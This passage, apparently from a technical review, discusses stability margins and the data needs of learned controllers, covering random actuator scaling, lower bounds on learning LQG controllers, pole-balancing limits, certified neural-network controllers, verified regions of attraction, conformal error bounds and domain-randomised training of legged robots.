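Venkataraman and Seiler trained with b at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, repeating the training at each level 20 times on Doyle's plant and 25 times on the flexible aircraft. On both plants, a larger b gave larger disk margins on average and a higher LQG cost. A designer can use b to choose how much nominal performance to give up for robustness. For plants with several inputs, Venkataraman and Seiler recommend an independent random factor on each input, which would also expose a policy to the kind of combined error that destabilised the spinning satellite.

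Random scaling changes only the gain, so a policy might handle every drawn factor and still tolerate very little extra delay. The disk margin measures tolerance to combined gain and phase changes, so its increase is reassuring for these two plants. Venkataraman and Seiler left a theoretical explanation to later work.

They also considered changing the reward, since a smaller penalty on state errors improves the margins of Doyle's plant. In a more complicated problem, it may be hard to guess which change to the reward would help, whereas the random factor directly represents the error the designer is worried about.

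### How much data a fragile plant demands

In practice, a learner has to estimate from trials what Venkataraman and Seiler calculated exactly. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) proves that this estimation can become arbitrarily hard. If a plant is partially observed and its measurements respond only weakly to its inputs, gradient estimates are necessarily noisy, however the designer represents the policy. Controllers close to the edge of stability can also be hard to learn, and for some plants the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

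Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, derived a limit for every algorithm that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a controller. The excess cost is the learned controller's cost on the real plant minus the lowest possible cost. Their theorem states that

worst expected excess cost ≥ Tr(H FI⁻¹)/(4N).

N is the number of independent recorded runs. "Worst" means the least favourable plant within a small distance ε of the nominal one. If an algorithm were judged on the nominal plant alone, it could score perfectly by ignoring the data and always returning the controller for that plant.

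FI is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one run gives about the plant's unknown parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the parameter values used to design the controller. It is large when a small error in those values makes the controller much worse. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which adds up the contributions of the different parameters.

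With a single unknown number, the bound is H/(4N·FI). Its form follows from a rough argument. After N runs, a good estimate has a variance of about 1/(N·FI), and an error of size e raises the cost by about He²/2, so the average excess cost is H/(2N·FI). Given enough data, an engineer can achieve this by fitting a model and designing the LQG controller as if the fit were exact. The lower bound is half as large, so no other method can improve on this one by more than a factor of two in the long run.

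The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, the model has the right form, and the recorded data carry information about every unknown. The learner must return a fixed linear controller, which excludes adaptive ones, and there must be a common limit on how strongly the allowed controllers amplify signals in the nominal loop. N must also exceed a threshold that depends on the plant, how the data were collected, and ε. Below that threshold, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better than any learned controller.

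Lee and colleagues applied the bound to a relative of Doyle's plant in discrete time:

x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + x₂(t) + w(t),
x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + βu(t) + w(t),
y(t) = x₁(t) + v(t).

The unknown number is the actuator strength β, whose true value is 1. The cost per step is (x₁ + x₂)² + σu². In this example σ is both the penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise v, while the disturbance w has variance 1. For small σ,

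H ≈ 2048 σ^(−3/2).

The regulator and the filter each have a pole near 1 − √σ, and a sampled loop becomes unstable when a pole reaches magnitude 1. Either pole alone would make the relevant quantities grow only as σ^(−1/2). They grow faster because an error in β couples the filter to the regulator.

If engineers collect the data with a fixed stabilising controller, the Fisher information approaches a constant as σ shrinks. The excess cost is then proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)). Making σ 100 times smaller multiplies H by 100^(3/2) = 1,000, so the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost. The optimal cost stays finite. Better sensors and a smaller penalty on control effort thus make the plant far harder to learn, which matches Doyle's finding that they shrink the stability margins.

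The factor of 1,000 holds only once data are plentiful, and the number of runs needed to reach that point may grow by an even larger factor. At zero frequency, the loop gain of the optimal controller on this plant is about −(1 − σ/8), so the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than modelled by a fraction σ/8, or roughly a tenth of a per cent for σ = 0.01. An engineer who designs from an estimate of β therefore needs an error well below σ/8 to be confident of a stable loop. Since the typical error falls as 1/√N, N has to grow as 1/σ². If σ is 100 times smaller, this method needs 10,000 times as many runs to produce a stable loop reliably.

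### Other plants, and a model of the wrong form

H can be large even if the plant is stable or the controller measures all its states. In a stable variant of the plant, Lee and colleagues found H ≈ 2.53 σ^(−3/2), which has the same exponent as for the original plant but a constant about 800 times smaller. When the controller measures both states of the original plant, H grows only as 9/√σ, so reducing σ by a factor of 100 raises H tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The upper gain margin still shrinks towards zero, because the LQR guarantee of 1977 applies only to controllers that act in continuous time.

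Another of their plants first responds in the wrong direction because it has a zero at 1 + ξ, just beyond its two poles at 1. As ξ shrinks, the bound on excess cost grows as ξ⁻⁴/N, so halving ξ requires about 16 times the data for the same excess cost. The optimal cost for a known plant also rises, but more slowly, so the excess cost from learning eventually exceeds it.

A plant can also be both sensitive and hard to identify. In one example, a sensor measures x₁ + sx₂, and as s grows, H rises as 86s while the Fisher information falls as 18.6/s². Making s ten times larger therefore requires 1,000 times as much data, although the optimal cost levels off at 28. Adding strong random inputs during data collection multiplied the information by nearly 1,000, but it still fell as 1/s². With a different disturbance and moderate values of s, a larger s lowered the control cost and the sensitivity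 but slowed learning, so the best sensor in that case depends on how much data the engineer can collect.

Data collected under good control can lack information the learner needs, because of the same lack of excitation that Åström blamed in the Rohrs example. If a plant follows x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + noise and the recorded controller was always u = −kx, the data can be used to estimate only a − bk, not a and b separately. Lee and colleagues show that a nearly optimal controller can cause information to be lost in the direction that matters for improving it. Adding random test inputs restores the missing information.

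The earlier examples assume that the model has the right form. In the last example, the learner estimates how strongly the actuator affects x₁ but wrongly takes its effect on x₂ to be 1 + ε, when the true value is 1. The estimate converges to the correct value, but the controller's excess cost remains about ε²H. More data cannot reduce it, because the learner never adjusts the incorrect value. Of these examples, this is the closest to a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator, where additional trials only bring the policy closer to the optimum for the simulated plant.

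### Balancing a pole from a partial view

Doyle's plant is contrived, and Lee and colleagues say the same of their version. Stein's example of balancing a stick is a more familiar test of whether the limits of robust control also predict what is hard to learn. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows how the difficulty of balancing depends on which point on the stick a person watches.

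Treat the stick as a weightless pole of length ℓ with a mass m at its end, standing on a hand or cart of mass M. The person watches a point at height ℓ₀ and reacts after a delay τ. The plant has an unstable pole p = √((M + m)g/(Mℓ)), where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the watched point lies below the end, the plant also has a zero at q = √(g/(ℓ − ℓ₀)) in the right half-plane. The hand and stick can then move together in such a way that the watched point stays still while the stick falls. For any controller,

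peak |T| ≥ e^(pτ) × (q + p)/|q − p|.

|T| limits the model error that the loop tolerates, as in H-infinity design, and is also the factor by which the loop amplifies sensor noise. When the person watches the end of the stick, the second factor is 1.

With a one-metre stick, a delay of 0.3 seconds and the masses that Leong and Doyle used for an arm and a light stick, the peak is at least 2.6 if the person watches the end of the stick. This lower bound rises to 9.1 if the person watches a point at 0.7 metres instead. For a 0.7-metre stick watched at its end, the bound is 3.1. Watching a point below the end of a long stick is thus much worse than watching the end of a short one. Readers can check this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of the tip.

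Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, turned this into a learning experiment. They simulated a one-metre pole on a cart, with its highest visible point at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres. The controllers received either the exact position of this point or a neural network's estimate of it from depth or colour images. The typical error was 0.03 per cent of the range for depth images and 0.25 per cent for colour images.

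One group of controllers was trained for up to 10,000 episodes with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. These controllers took the last 200 position estimates as input and received a reward for every step that the pole stayed up. The other group used H-infinity design on a linear model fitted to recorded data. A test run succeeded if the pole stayed within 15° of vertical and the cart stayed on its short track for ten seconds. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded, with reinforcement learning first and H-infinity second.

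| Highest visible point | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100 / 76 | 100 / 66 | 58 / 35 |
| 0.9 m | 100 / 57 | 99 / 41 | 1 / 31 |
| 0.8 m | 100 / 26 | 69 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The formula of Xu and colleagues gives a smallest possible peak of |T| of about 2.1, 2.9 and 3.9 for the three lower points in this simulation, which has no reaction delay. Performance fell in the predicted order as they hid more of the pole, and noise did more harm when the visible point was low. The tiny errors in the depth images made no difference at 1.0 metre but reduced reinforcement learning's success rate from 100 to 69 per cent at 0.8 metres. The learning curves, from five training runs per setting, also rose more slowly for lower points and noisier images.

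The limit does not explain every result in the table. Even with the exact position, where there is no sensor noise to amplify, no learned policy balanced the pole from the 0.7-metre point. Xu and colleagues suspect that on such a plant only nearly optimal policies keep the pole up long enough to earn a useful reward, so the learner has little to guide it. They did not test this. They also trained and tested the policies on the same simulated plant, so the percentages measure how hard the task is to learn, not how much model error a successful policy would tolerate.

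The H-infinity controllers scored lower for a different reason. They balanced the pole well when it started close to vertical but failed almost at once from larger angles, where the linear model was no longer accurate. However, they reached their best performance with a few hundred data points, fewer than the steps in one full episode of the reinforcement-learning training.

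## Neural-network controllers with proved or measured margins

Venkataraman and Seiler got larger margins on average by varying the actuator's strength at random, but this did not guarantee a margin for any single policy. Junnarkar and colleagues instead required a neural-network controller to meet a disk margin throughout training. This takes a proof that the network stabilises every plant in a stated set, and a computer must be able to repeat the proof after each learning step.

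### Bounds on activation functions and model error

Each unit of a neural network sums its weighted inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function. The curve makes the controller nonlinear, so engineers cannot calculate a margin from its frequency response.

A sector bound replaces the exact curve of an activation function with a range that contains it. The function tanh(v) is close to v for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so its graph lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v, where w is the output. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, note that the ReLU, which returns v if it is positive and zero otherwise, lies in the same sector. Both functions satisfy w(v − w) ≥ 0. A proof that uses only this inequality treats the unit as a gain that can take any value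 from 0 to 1 and change from moment to moment.

Model error gets a similar bound. Suppose the error receives a signal v_p and returns a signal w_p, which is added to the plant's input. The error has a gain of at most α if, for every time T,

∫₀ᵀ (α²v_p² − w_p²) dt ≥ 0.

The output energy is at most α² times the input energy. This bound is an integral quadratic constraint, an inequality on the integral of a quadratic expression in a block's input and output. The sector bound is another, because w(v − w) is never negative and so neither is its integral. With the right choice of v_p, α is the disk margin.

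### One inequality for the whole loop

A Lyapunov function V(x) is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. It resembles the energy of a swing with friction, which decreases until the swing hangs still. If such a function exists, the loop is stable. The convergence proof for the simple adaptive controller used a Lyapunov function.

A plant with one state and a network with one unit show how the bounds fit together. The plant is ẋ = x + u, which runs away without control. The controller asks for ũ = −2x − 2w, where w = tanh(x), and the plant receives u = ũ + d, where d is the output of a model error with a gain of at most ½. Take V = x². Then

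V̇ + (¼ũ² − d²) + 2w(x − w) = −(x − d)² − w².

The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, the gain bound keeps the integral of the second term from being negative, and the sector bound does the same for the third term. So V never exceeds its starting value, and if the gain of the error is below ½, the state goes to zero. This inequality covers every actuator strength between 0.5 and 1.5 times the nominal value, as well as errors of the same size that lag or vary with time.

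For larger networks, a computer searches for a similar identity. It sets V = xᵀXx, where x now includes the controller's internal states, and multiplies each constraint by an adjustable non-negative multiplier. The sum is a quadratic expression with a single symmetric matrix. If the computer finds a positive definite X and multipliers for which this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the loop is stable for every activation function and model error within the bounds. In the example above, X is 1, the multipliers are 1 for the gain bound and 2 for the sector bound, and the eigenvalues are 0, −1 and −2. For a fixed controller, the search is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves reliably. Repeating it with different values of α gives the largest disk margin provable with this method.

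The proof can fail for a stabilising controller because it ignores how the network's units are related. Suppose the controller is u = −2x + 5 tanh(x) − 5 tanh(x), with a separate unit for each tanh. The two units always cancel, leaving u = −2x, which stabilises the loop. But the sector bounds also allow the first unit a gain of 1 while the second has a gain of 0. That would make the controller u = 3x and the loop unstable, so no such certificate exists for this network.

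### Training inside the certified set

Junnarkar and colleagues alternate between improving the reward and enforcing the margin. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm first changes the network's weights from θ to θ′. The program then searches for a proof of the required disk margin with θ′ held fixed. If it finds one, training continues from θ′.

If it fails, the program moves the weights back into the certified set, a step called projection. Ideally it would pick the certified weights closest to θ′, but searching for them directly is intractable because the matrix inequality contains products of the weights with X. The 2022 method by Junnarkar and colleagues replaces these products with new variables, which make the inequality convex and efficient to solve. The program finds the closest certified point in the new variables and takes X and the activation multipliers from it. With those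 fixed, it finds the certified weights closest to θ′ and starts the next learning step from there. Every controller it keeps therefore has a proof, though a better controller with a different X may lie nearby.

An earlier method, from *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018), certifies a region of policies in advance. It calculates how steeply a policy's outputs may change with its inputs with stability still guaranteed. In the one-unit example, ũ falls by between 2 and 4 for each unit increase in x, at every value of x. Any policy whose slopes stay within the calculated limits is certified, even while learning is still changing its weights. The method requires the linear part of the plant to be stable without control, so it does not apply to the plant in that example.

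### A cart carrying a flexible rod

Junnarkar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart carrying a one-metre flexible rod. The controller measures the position of the rod's tip and pushes the cart to bring both cart and rod to rest at the origin. They required a disk margin of α = 0.353, which guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 (about 3 dB) and for phase changes of up to 20°. These margins are about half those that aircraft designers usually require.

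Each type of controller was trained three times. The certified network had two internal states and 16 tanh units. Of the two unconstrained networks, one had the same form and the other was an ordinary network with two layers of 19 units.

| Controller | Certified disk margin | Mean reward, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
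| Certified linear controller | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The certified network scored about 50 per cent more than a linear controller with the same guarantee and 25 per cent less than networks with no guarantee. Junnarkar and colleagues regard this as the usual trade-off between performance and robustness.

The reward function makes this trade-off hard to interpret. At each of 2,000 steps, the controller received exp(−‖x‖²) + exp(−u²), where x is the state and u the force. A controller that never pushed the cart would receive 2,000 from the second term alone, more than the certified linear controller's total. But it would let the cart drift, so it could not be certified. Each trial lasted only two seconds, so an unconstrained network could also score well even if the cart drifted away later. Some of the lost reward may therefore be due to the stability requirement rather than the margin.

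Junnarkar and colleagues also report no test in which they changed the plant's gain or added a delay, so it is unclear whether the unconstrained networks had adequate margins. The experiment shows what was given up to obtain the guarantee, but not what failures the guarantee prevented. Turchetta and colleagues provide better evidence on prevented failures, because their pendulum experiments compared policies with and without a margin objective on altered hardware.

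The certificate does not cover the plant used in training. Training used the flexible rod, but the proof used a simpler model in which the rod is rigid and the cart and rod move as one mass. With the published dimensions and the normal stiffness of steel, the rod vibrates at about 244 radians per second. At that frequency the tip of the flexible rod responds about 32 times as strongly as the rigid model predicts, while the certificate allows for a factor of at most 1.43. The loop may still be stable, because the controller may hardly react to such fast signals, but the certificate does not prove it. An error bound that grows with frequency, like W(ω) in H-infinity design, would suit this plant better.

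The simulation also capped the force at 20 newtons, a limit that the rigid model omits. Cutting a demand of 28.6 newtons to 20 is equivalent to a gain of 0.70, so the certificate covers the cap for demands up to 28.6 newtons, provided the model has no other errors. There is no proof for larger demands.

### Measuring a margin by making the loop fail

Testers can also measure a margin by adding gain or delay to a running loop until it fails. In the method of Turchetta and colleagues, the tester tries the middle delay in a list of candidates, then repeats the search among the longer delays if the loop was stable and among the shorter ones if it was not. With 32 candidates, the tester tries about five delays, which takes roughly two minutes if each delay gets five runs of five seconds. The search assumes that a loop that fails at one delay also fails at every longer one. Turchetta and colleagues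 found the gain margin less noisy to estimate than the delay margin, which may be why it was the more useful training objective on their pendulum.

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, measured the margins of an autopilot that included a neural network. They simulated a 204-kilogram airframe that flies at two to four times the speed of sound, steers with tail fins and is unstable without control. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units. It took the angle of attack, speed and height as inputs and set the four gains of a conventional autopilot, which moved the fins.

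The network that set the gains could follow commands different from those in training, but a network that learned to command the fins directly could not. The gain-setting network also tolerated random errors of up to 40 per cent in the aerodynamic coefficients, although it had been trained without them. These errors changed how the airframe approached the commanded acceleration but not how closely it finally held that acceleration.

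Shin and colleagues measured the gain margin by amplifying the actuator command until the loop became unstable. To measure the phase margin, they increased a delay Δt until the loop oscillated, then calculated 360 f Δt, where f is the frequency of the oscillation. For example, a loop that starts to oscillate twice a second with a delay of 0.0625 seconds has a phase margin of 45°. At heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, the autopilot had a gain margin of more than 6 dB and a phase margin of more than 45°.

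These figures would meet the usual aircraft requirement for higher gain and added lag. But an unstable airframe also needs a minimum gain, and Shin and colleagues tested only increases in gain. They trained the network for altitudes up to 14 kilometres, where the air is thinner and the fins are less effective, but reported margins only up to 10 kilometres. Their actuator model has no limit on how fast the fins can move, so the test could not reveal the loss of phase margin that contributed to the Gripen accidents.

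### How the starting state changes the answer

The stability margin of a nonlinear loop may depend on where the loop starts, unlike that of a linear loop. The controller ũ = −2x − 2 tanh(x) has a gain of 4 for small x and close to 2 for large x. Suppose the actuator delivers only m times the requested input. The table shows how small m can be before x no longer returns to zero.

| Starting value of x | Lowest tolerable actuator strength m |
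|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| Any value | 0.50 |

A tester who starts every run near the target, as Turchetta and colleagues did, would measure a limit of 0.25. A gust that pushed x to 4 would cause a failure at m = 0.35, even though that strength is well inside the measured margin. The hand proof gives 0.50 because it must hold for every starting state. In this case, that limit is exact for the loop as a whole, though it looks pessimistic beside the measurement.

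The delay a controller is found to tolerate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. For small deviations, the same loop becomes unstable at a delay of 0.34 time units. At larger deviations, the controller's effective gain is lower and the loop tolerates more delay, up to about 0.60. With a delay of 0.4, small deviations therefore grow until they settle into a steady oscillation with an amplitude of roughly 1.6. This run would pass a test that requires x to stay between −2 and 2, but fail one that requires x to stay between −1 and 1.

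For a neural network with many inputs, a measured margin therefore needs a description of the starting states, commands and failure criterion behind it.

### Verified regions of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system returns to its target. With an actuator strength of m = 0.4, the example has a region of attraction from x = −4 to x = 4. In larger systems no formula gives the region, but engineers can use a Lyapunov function V to prove that it contains the set where V ≤ c, for some chosen level c. They show that V falls everywhere in this set except at the target. A path that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c. If the set is bounded, the path must end at the target.

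The difficulty is checking infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program α,β-CROWN does this. The engineer writes the plant, the controller and V as one calculation made of simple operations. The program first searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it calculates a guaranteed bound on the condition over a box of states. If the bound does not prove the condition, the program splits the box and tries again on each part.

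The tighter the bounds, the fewer parts the verifier has to split the region into. In the example with m = 0.4, a positive x falls whenever 0.8 tanh(x) − 0.2x is positive. To prove that this holds for all x from 0.1 to 3.9, the simplest method subtracts the largest value of the second term, 0.78, from the smallest value of the first, 0.08. The resulting lower bound of −0.70 is negative, so it doesn't prove that x falls, and the method must repeatedly halve the interval, ending with six pieces, to finish the proof. α,β-CROWN instead bounds each curve above and below with straight lines. On this interval, tanh lies above the straight line between its end points. Replacing tanh with that line gives a lower bound that falls linearly from 0.06 at x = 0.1 to 0.02 at x = 3.9. This bound is positive throughout, which completes the proof without splitting the interval.

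A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes tends to grow quickly with the number of state variables. Cutting every direction into ten gives 10,000 boxes for a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, and a trillion for a three-dimensional quadrotor, which has twelve. The program needs fewer boxes because it splits only unresolved ones, usually along the direction that affects the bound most. Even so, Li and colleagues illustrate the method with small examples, such as a plant with one state variable and a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. They set a 30-second limit for that example, and the result is inconclusive if time runs out.

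Engineers also need a controller and a Lyapunov function that will pass the check. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a network for each at the same time in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. The first stage uses a function W, studied by Zubov, that adds up the distance from the target over the whole future path from a starting state, then compresses the total to a number between 0 and 1. W is near 0 for states that return quickly and equals 1 for states that never return, so the region of attraction is exactly the set where W is below 1.

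This function also guides the choice of training states. For the pole on a cart, the final region occupied less than 1 per cent of the box used in training, so almost all randomly chosen states would have been outside it. Li and colleagues train on a mixture of states inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarge the box as paths that return travel further out. In the second stage, the computer repeatedly searches for states where V rises and retrains both networks on them. Without the first stage, these counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.

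The resulting regions were between 5 and 150,000 times larger by volume than those from earlier methods. Volume ratios grow quickly with the number of state variables, so in a system with six, a region 150,000 times larger extends only about seven times as far in each direction. On the systems that Li and colleagues could verify, the new check was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver for problems with real numbers.

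The proof excludes a small area around the target because the trained V is not exactly zero there. It therefore guarantees only that the system comes close to the target and stays close, which is enough for most practical purposes.

### The plant model and the camera

A verified region of attraction applies to one plant model. In the example, the region extends to x = 4 when m = 0.4, but only to x = 1.3 when m = 0.3. An actuator 25 per cent weaker than modelled would remove about two-thirds of the region, and a proof for m = 0.4 alone would not show this loss. An engineer can add m to the verifier's inputs and require the condition to hold for a range of strengths. Each parameter added this way gives the verifier another dimension to split, and a single V must work for every plant in the range.

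The matrix inequality of Junnarkar and colleagues covers a large set of model errors, including time-varying ones, but it applies only to plants that are linear apart from parts with similar bounds. The box-splitting method handles strongly nonlinear plants, such as a pole that starts far from vertical, but covers only the errors the engineer has written into the model. Collisions, slipping wheels and turbulent air are hard to model accurately for either method.

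Cameras add a more basic problem, because the proof needs a formula for the image the camera would produce in each state, including lighting, shadows and the background. The proof has to follow the whole loop, from the plant's state to the image, through the network to the action, and back to the state. The network is not the main obstacle, since α,β-CROWN can process the convolutional layers that image networks use. Treating every pixel as a free input is hopeless, because even a small image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values correspond to no real scene.

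Engineers can avoid analysing the image by assuming a limit on the error of the position that the network infers from it. They can then treat the inferred position as a noisy measurement and prove stability for any error within the limit. But the limit has to come from test images, so the guarantee depends on how well those images represent the ones the network will receive in operation.

### Statistical bounds on model error

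Conformal prediction can set such a limit from a sample without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose an engineer records the largest model error in each of 19 runs of a machine. If the next run is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds the other 19 is therefore at most one in twenty, so the next run's error will stay within the largest recorded error with a probability of at least 95 per cent. With fewer than 19 runs, the method gives no finite limit at that confidence. With 99 runs, the engineer can use the 95th smallest error, which is less sensitive to a single bad run.

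In *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) train a policy to follow a planned path. They first fit a neural-network model of the plant to recorded data. They then train a second network to produce a measure of distance in which the gap between the actual and planned paths should shrink at a steady rate λ, a property called contraction. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to keep this distance small over the whole path.

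Contraction turns a limit on the model error into a limit on the tracking error. In one dimension, the tracking error e might obey ė = −λe + d, where d is the model error. If d never exceeds D, e eventually stays below D/λ, because above that value the contraction outweighs the model error. With D = 0.2 and λ = 2, the limit is 0.1. Cho and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of this form on the average tracking error, with the conformal limit in place of D. The bound holds with a probability the engineer chooses, such as 95 per cent.

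The policies were tested on simulated plants with four to ten state variables, from a car to a quadrotor, and on three real robots, one with wheels, one with flapping wings and one with six legs. These plants are larger than the two-variable rigid cart model, and the method does not need their exact equations. However, the theorem requires more assumptions, namely that some policy with the contraction property exists and that the trained policy tracks at least as well as that one. Training only penalises violations of the contraction condition at sampled states and does not prove that there are none elsewhere.

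The 95 per cent probability also depends on later runs being of the same kind as the calibration runs. They may not be once a new policy takes over, because it may fly faster or bank more steeply than the controller that produced the calibration data, and so reach states where the model is less accurate. A payload or a worn motor has the same effect. The engineer then has to record new calibration runs under the new conditions.

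## Legged robots trained in randomised simulators

Stability proofs need a plant model that is simple enough to analyse. A four-legged robot typically has twelve motor-driven joints, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Engineers therefore often train walking policies in a simulator and judge them by trials. Falls in simulation don't damage the robot, and one computer can simulate hundreds of robots at once. But any difference between the simulator and the real robot acts as a model error.

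### Why the best policy in simulation scores too high

Suppose an engineer has 100 policies, each with a true success rate of 70 per cent, runs each one 25 times and keeps the one with the most successes. By luck alone, the winner's score will average about 91 per cent, but the policy will succeed in 70 per cent of new runs. With 250 runs per policy, the winner's score would still average about 77 per cent.

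In this example the choice does no harm, because all the policies are equally good. If one of the 100 truly succeeded 80 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent, an engineer who ran each policy 25 times would pick the better one only about 9 per cent of the time. The engineer would also usually overestimate the chosen policy's success rate.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. Let ξ be the physical parameters of one simulator, such as masses and friction, and J(θ, ξ) the expected total reward of policy θ in it. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the policy's average reward over n randomly drawn simulators. The bias is

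E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)].

The bias is never negative, because the highest score in every sample is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, and that policy's score averages to its true value. Muratore and colleagues also prove that drawing more simulators never increases the bias.

This definition covers only the effects of which simulators happen to be drawn. If every simulator leaves out the play in a robot's gears, a learning algorithm can exploit that error too, and drawing more simulators does not help.

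Muratore and colleagues check whether a candidate policy has overfitted to the simulators it was trained on. They train further policies on new simulators, starting from the candidate, and measure how much more reward these policies earn there than the candidate does. If the gap may be too large, the algorithm trains a new candidate on more simulators.

Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two laboratory machines, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. A policy trained on a single nominal simulator solved each task in simulation but failed on the hardware in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and all 10 runs with the pole. Policies trained on randomised simulators succeeded in most runs. The estimated gap is meaningful only if the real machine lies within the randomised range, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

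### How domain randomisation works

An engineer first lists the uncertain parameters and picks a range for each. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (Truong, Nguyen and Doan, 2026) gives such a list for a small motor-driven pendulum on a tilting board. The pendulum is much simpler than a legged robot, but the procedure is the same. The table shows some of the ranges relative to the nominal values.

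| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Motor strength | 21 per cent lower to 26 per cent higher |
| Damping of the motor-driven arm | 68 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher |
| Inertia of the pendulum | 8 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 5 or 10 milliseconds (nominally 5) |

At the start of each trial, the program draws a value for every parameter and sets up the simulator with those values. For a legged robot, it typically also adds sensor noise and random pushes. The policy runs until the trial ends or the robot falls. Training is otherwise as usual, but the algorithm averages the reward over many different simulators.

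The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) identifies this average over parameters as the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. It adds that papers rarely discuss the details of their randomisation, although these are crucial. In the pendulum example, training covered an arm with a third of the nominal damping but not one with damping 10 per cent above nominal.

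Even within the randomised ranges, a policy with a high average score can fail in particular simulators. Suppose policy A scores 1,000 points per trial, except in the 1 per cent of simulators with the heaviest body and the slipperiest floor, where it falls at once and scores zero. Its average is 990 points. Policy B never falls and scores 980 points in every simulator, so training selects A. In Venkataraman and Seiler's linear plants, instability could dominate the average, but a walking trial usually ends when the robot falls, which limits how much a rare fall can lower the average.

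Some combinations of parameter values may also never occur in training. For example, a policy might fail only when eight independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, and the program draws such a simulator only about once in 100 million trials.

A designer can give bad cases more weight. Muratore and colleagues compared their method with one that optimises average performance over only the simulators where the policy performs worst. The policy from the second method performed better in difficult conditions such as low friction, but worse near the nominal values.

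### What a policy can infer from its recent history

A policy that receives only the current state has to use one compromise for every simulator. If it also receives recent states and commands, it can partly infer which simulator it is in. For example, suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = 2x_t + m u_t, where the actuator strength m is unknown. If the state was 1, the command was −1 and the next state is 1.2, then m must be 0.8, and the policy can then give stronger commands. With noisy measurements, it needs several steps to estimate m reliably.

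Giving a policy its recent commands as inputs also helps it handle delays. Truong and colleagues give their pendulum policy its last three commands, because a command from several steps earlier may still be taking effect.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method developed for legged robots, uses a separate neural network for this inference. Designers train the network to estimate the conditions from past states and actions in simulation, where the true conditions are known. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026) point out in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* that such a network is fixed after training and cannot represent disturbances more diverse than those it was trained on.

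Their alternative for drones gives the policy the coefficients of a flexible formula for the disturbance and updates them throughout the flight, which makes the loop adaptive again. The algorithm keeps the coefficients within the sets used in training, as adaptive controllers that use projection keep theirs within chosen limits. On small real drones, which faced wind, ground effects and a swinging payload of 20 per cent of the drone's mass, it followed the planned path up to 30 per cent more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

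### Training against an adversary

Domain randomisation draws disturbances without regard to the policy's weaknesses. In adversarial training, a second policy, the adversary, sees the plant's state and picks the disturbance. It learns to raise the same cost function that the controller learns to lower. Muratore and colleagues warn that an unrestricted adversary can always create situations in which the controller cannot succeed and so learns nothing.

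Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary by changing the objective to a ratio:

(expected total cost) / (expected total squared disturbance).

The total cost and the total squared disturbance both give less weight to later steps. The adversary's objective is to raise the ratio of cost to squared disturbance, and the controller's is to lower it. If the adversary increases every force by 10 per cent, the squared disturbance rises by 21 per cent, so the ratio rises only if the cost rises by more than 21 per cent. In a linear loop that starts at rest and has a quadratic cost, doubling every force quadruples both the cost and the squared disturbance. The ratio then doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance, and the adversary can raise it only by changing the direction and timing of the forces.

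The ratio resembles the quantity that H-infinity design minimises. H-infinity design takes the largest ratio over all disturbances, whereas this method uses the ratio that the current adversary produces. Lee and Lee therefore claim no formal guarantee.

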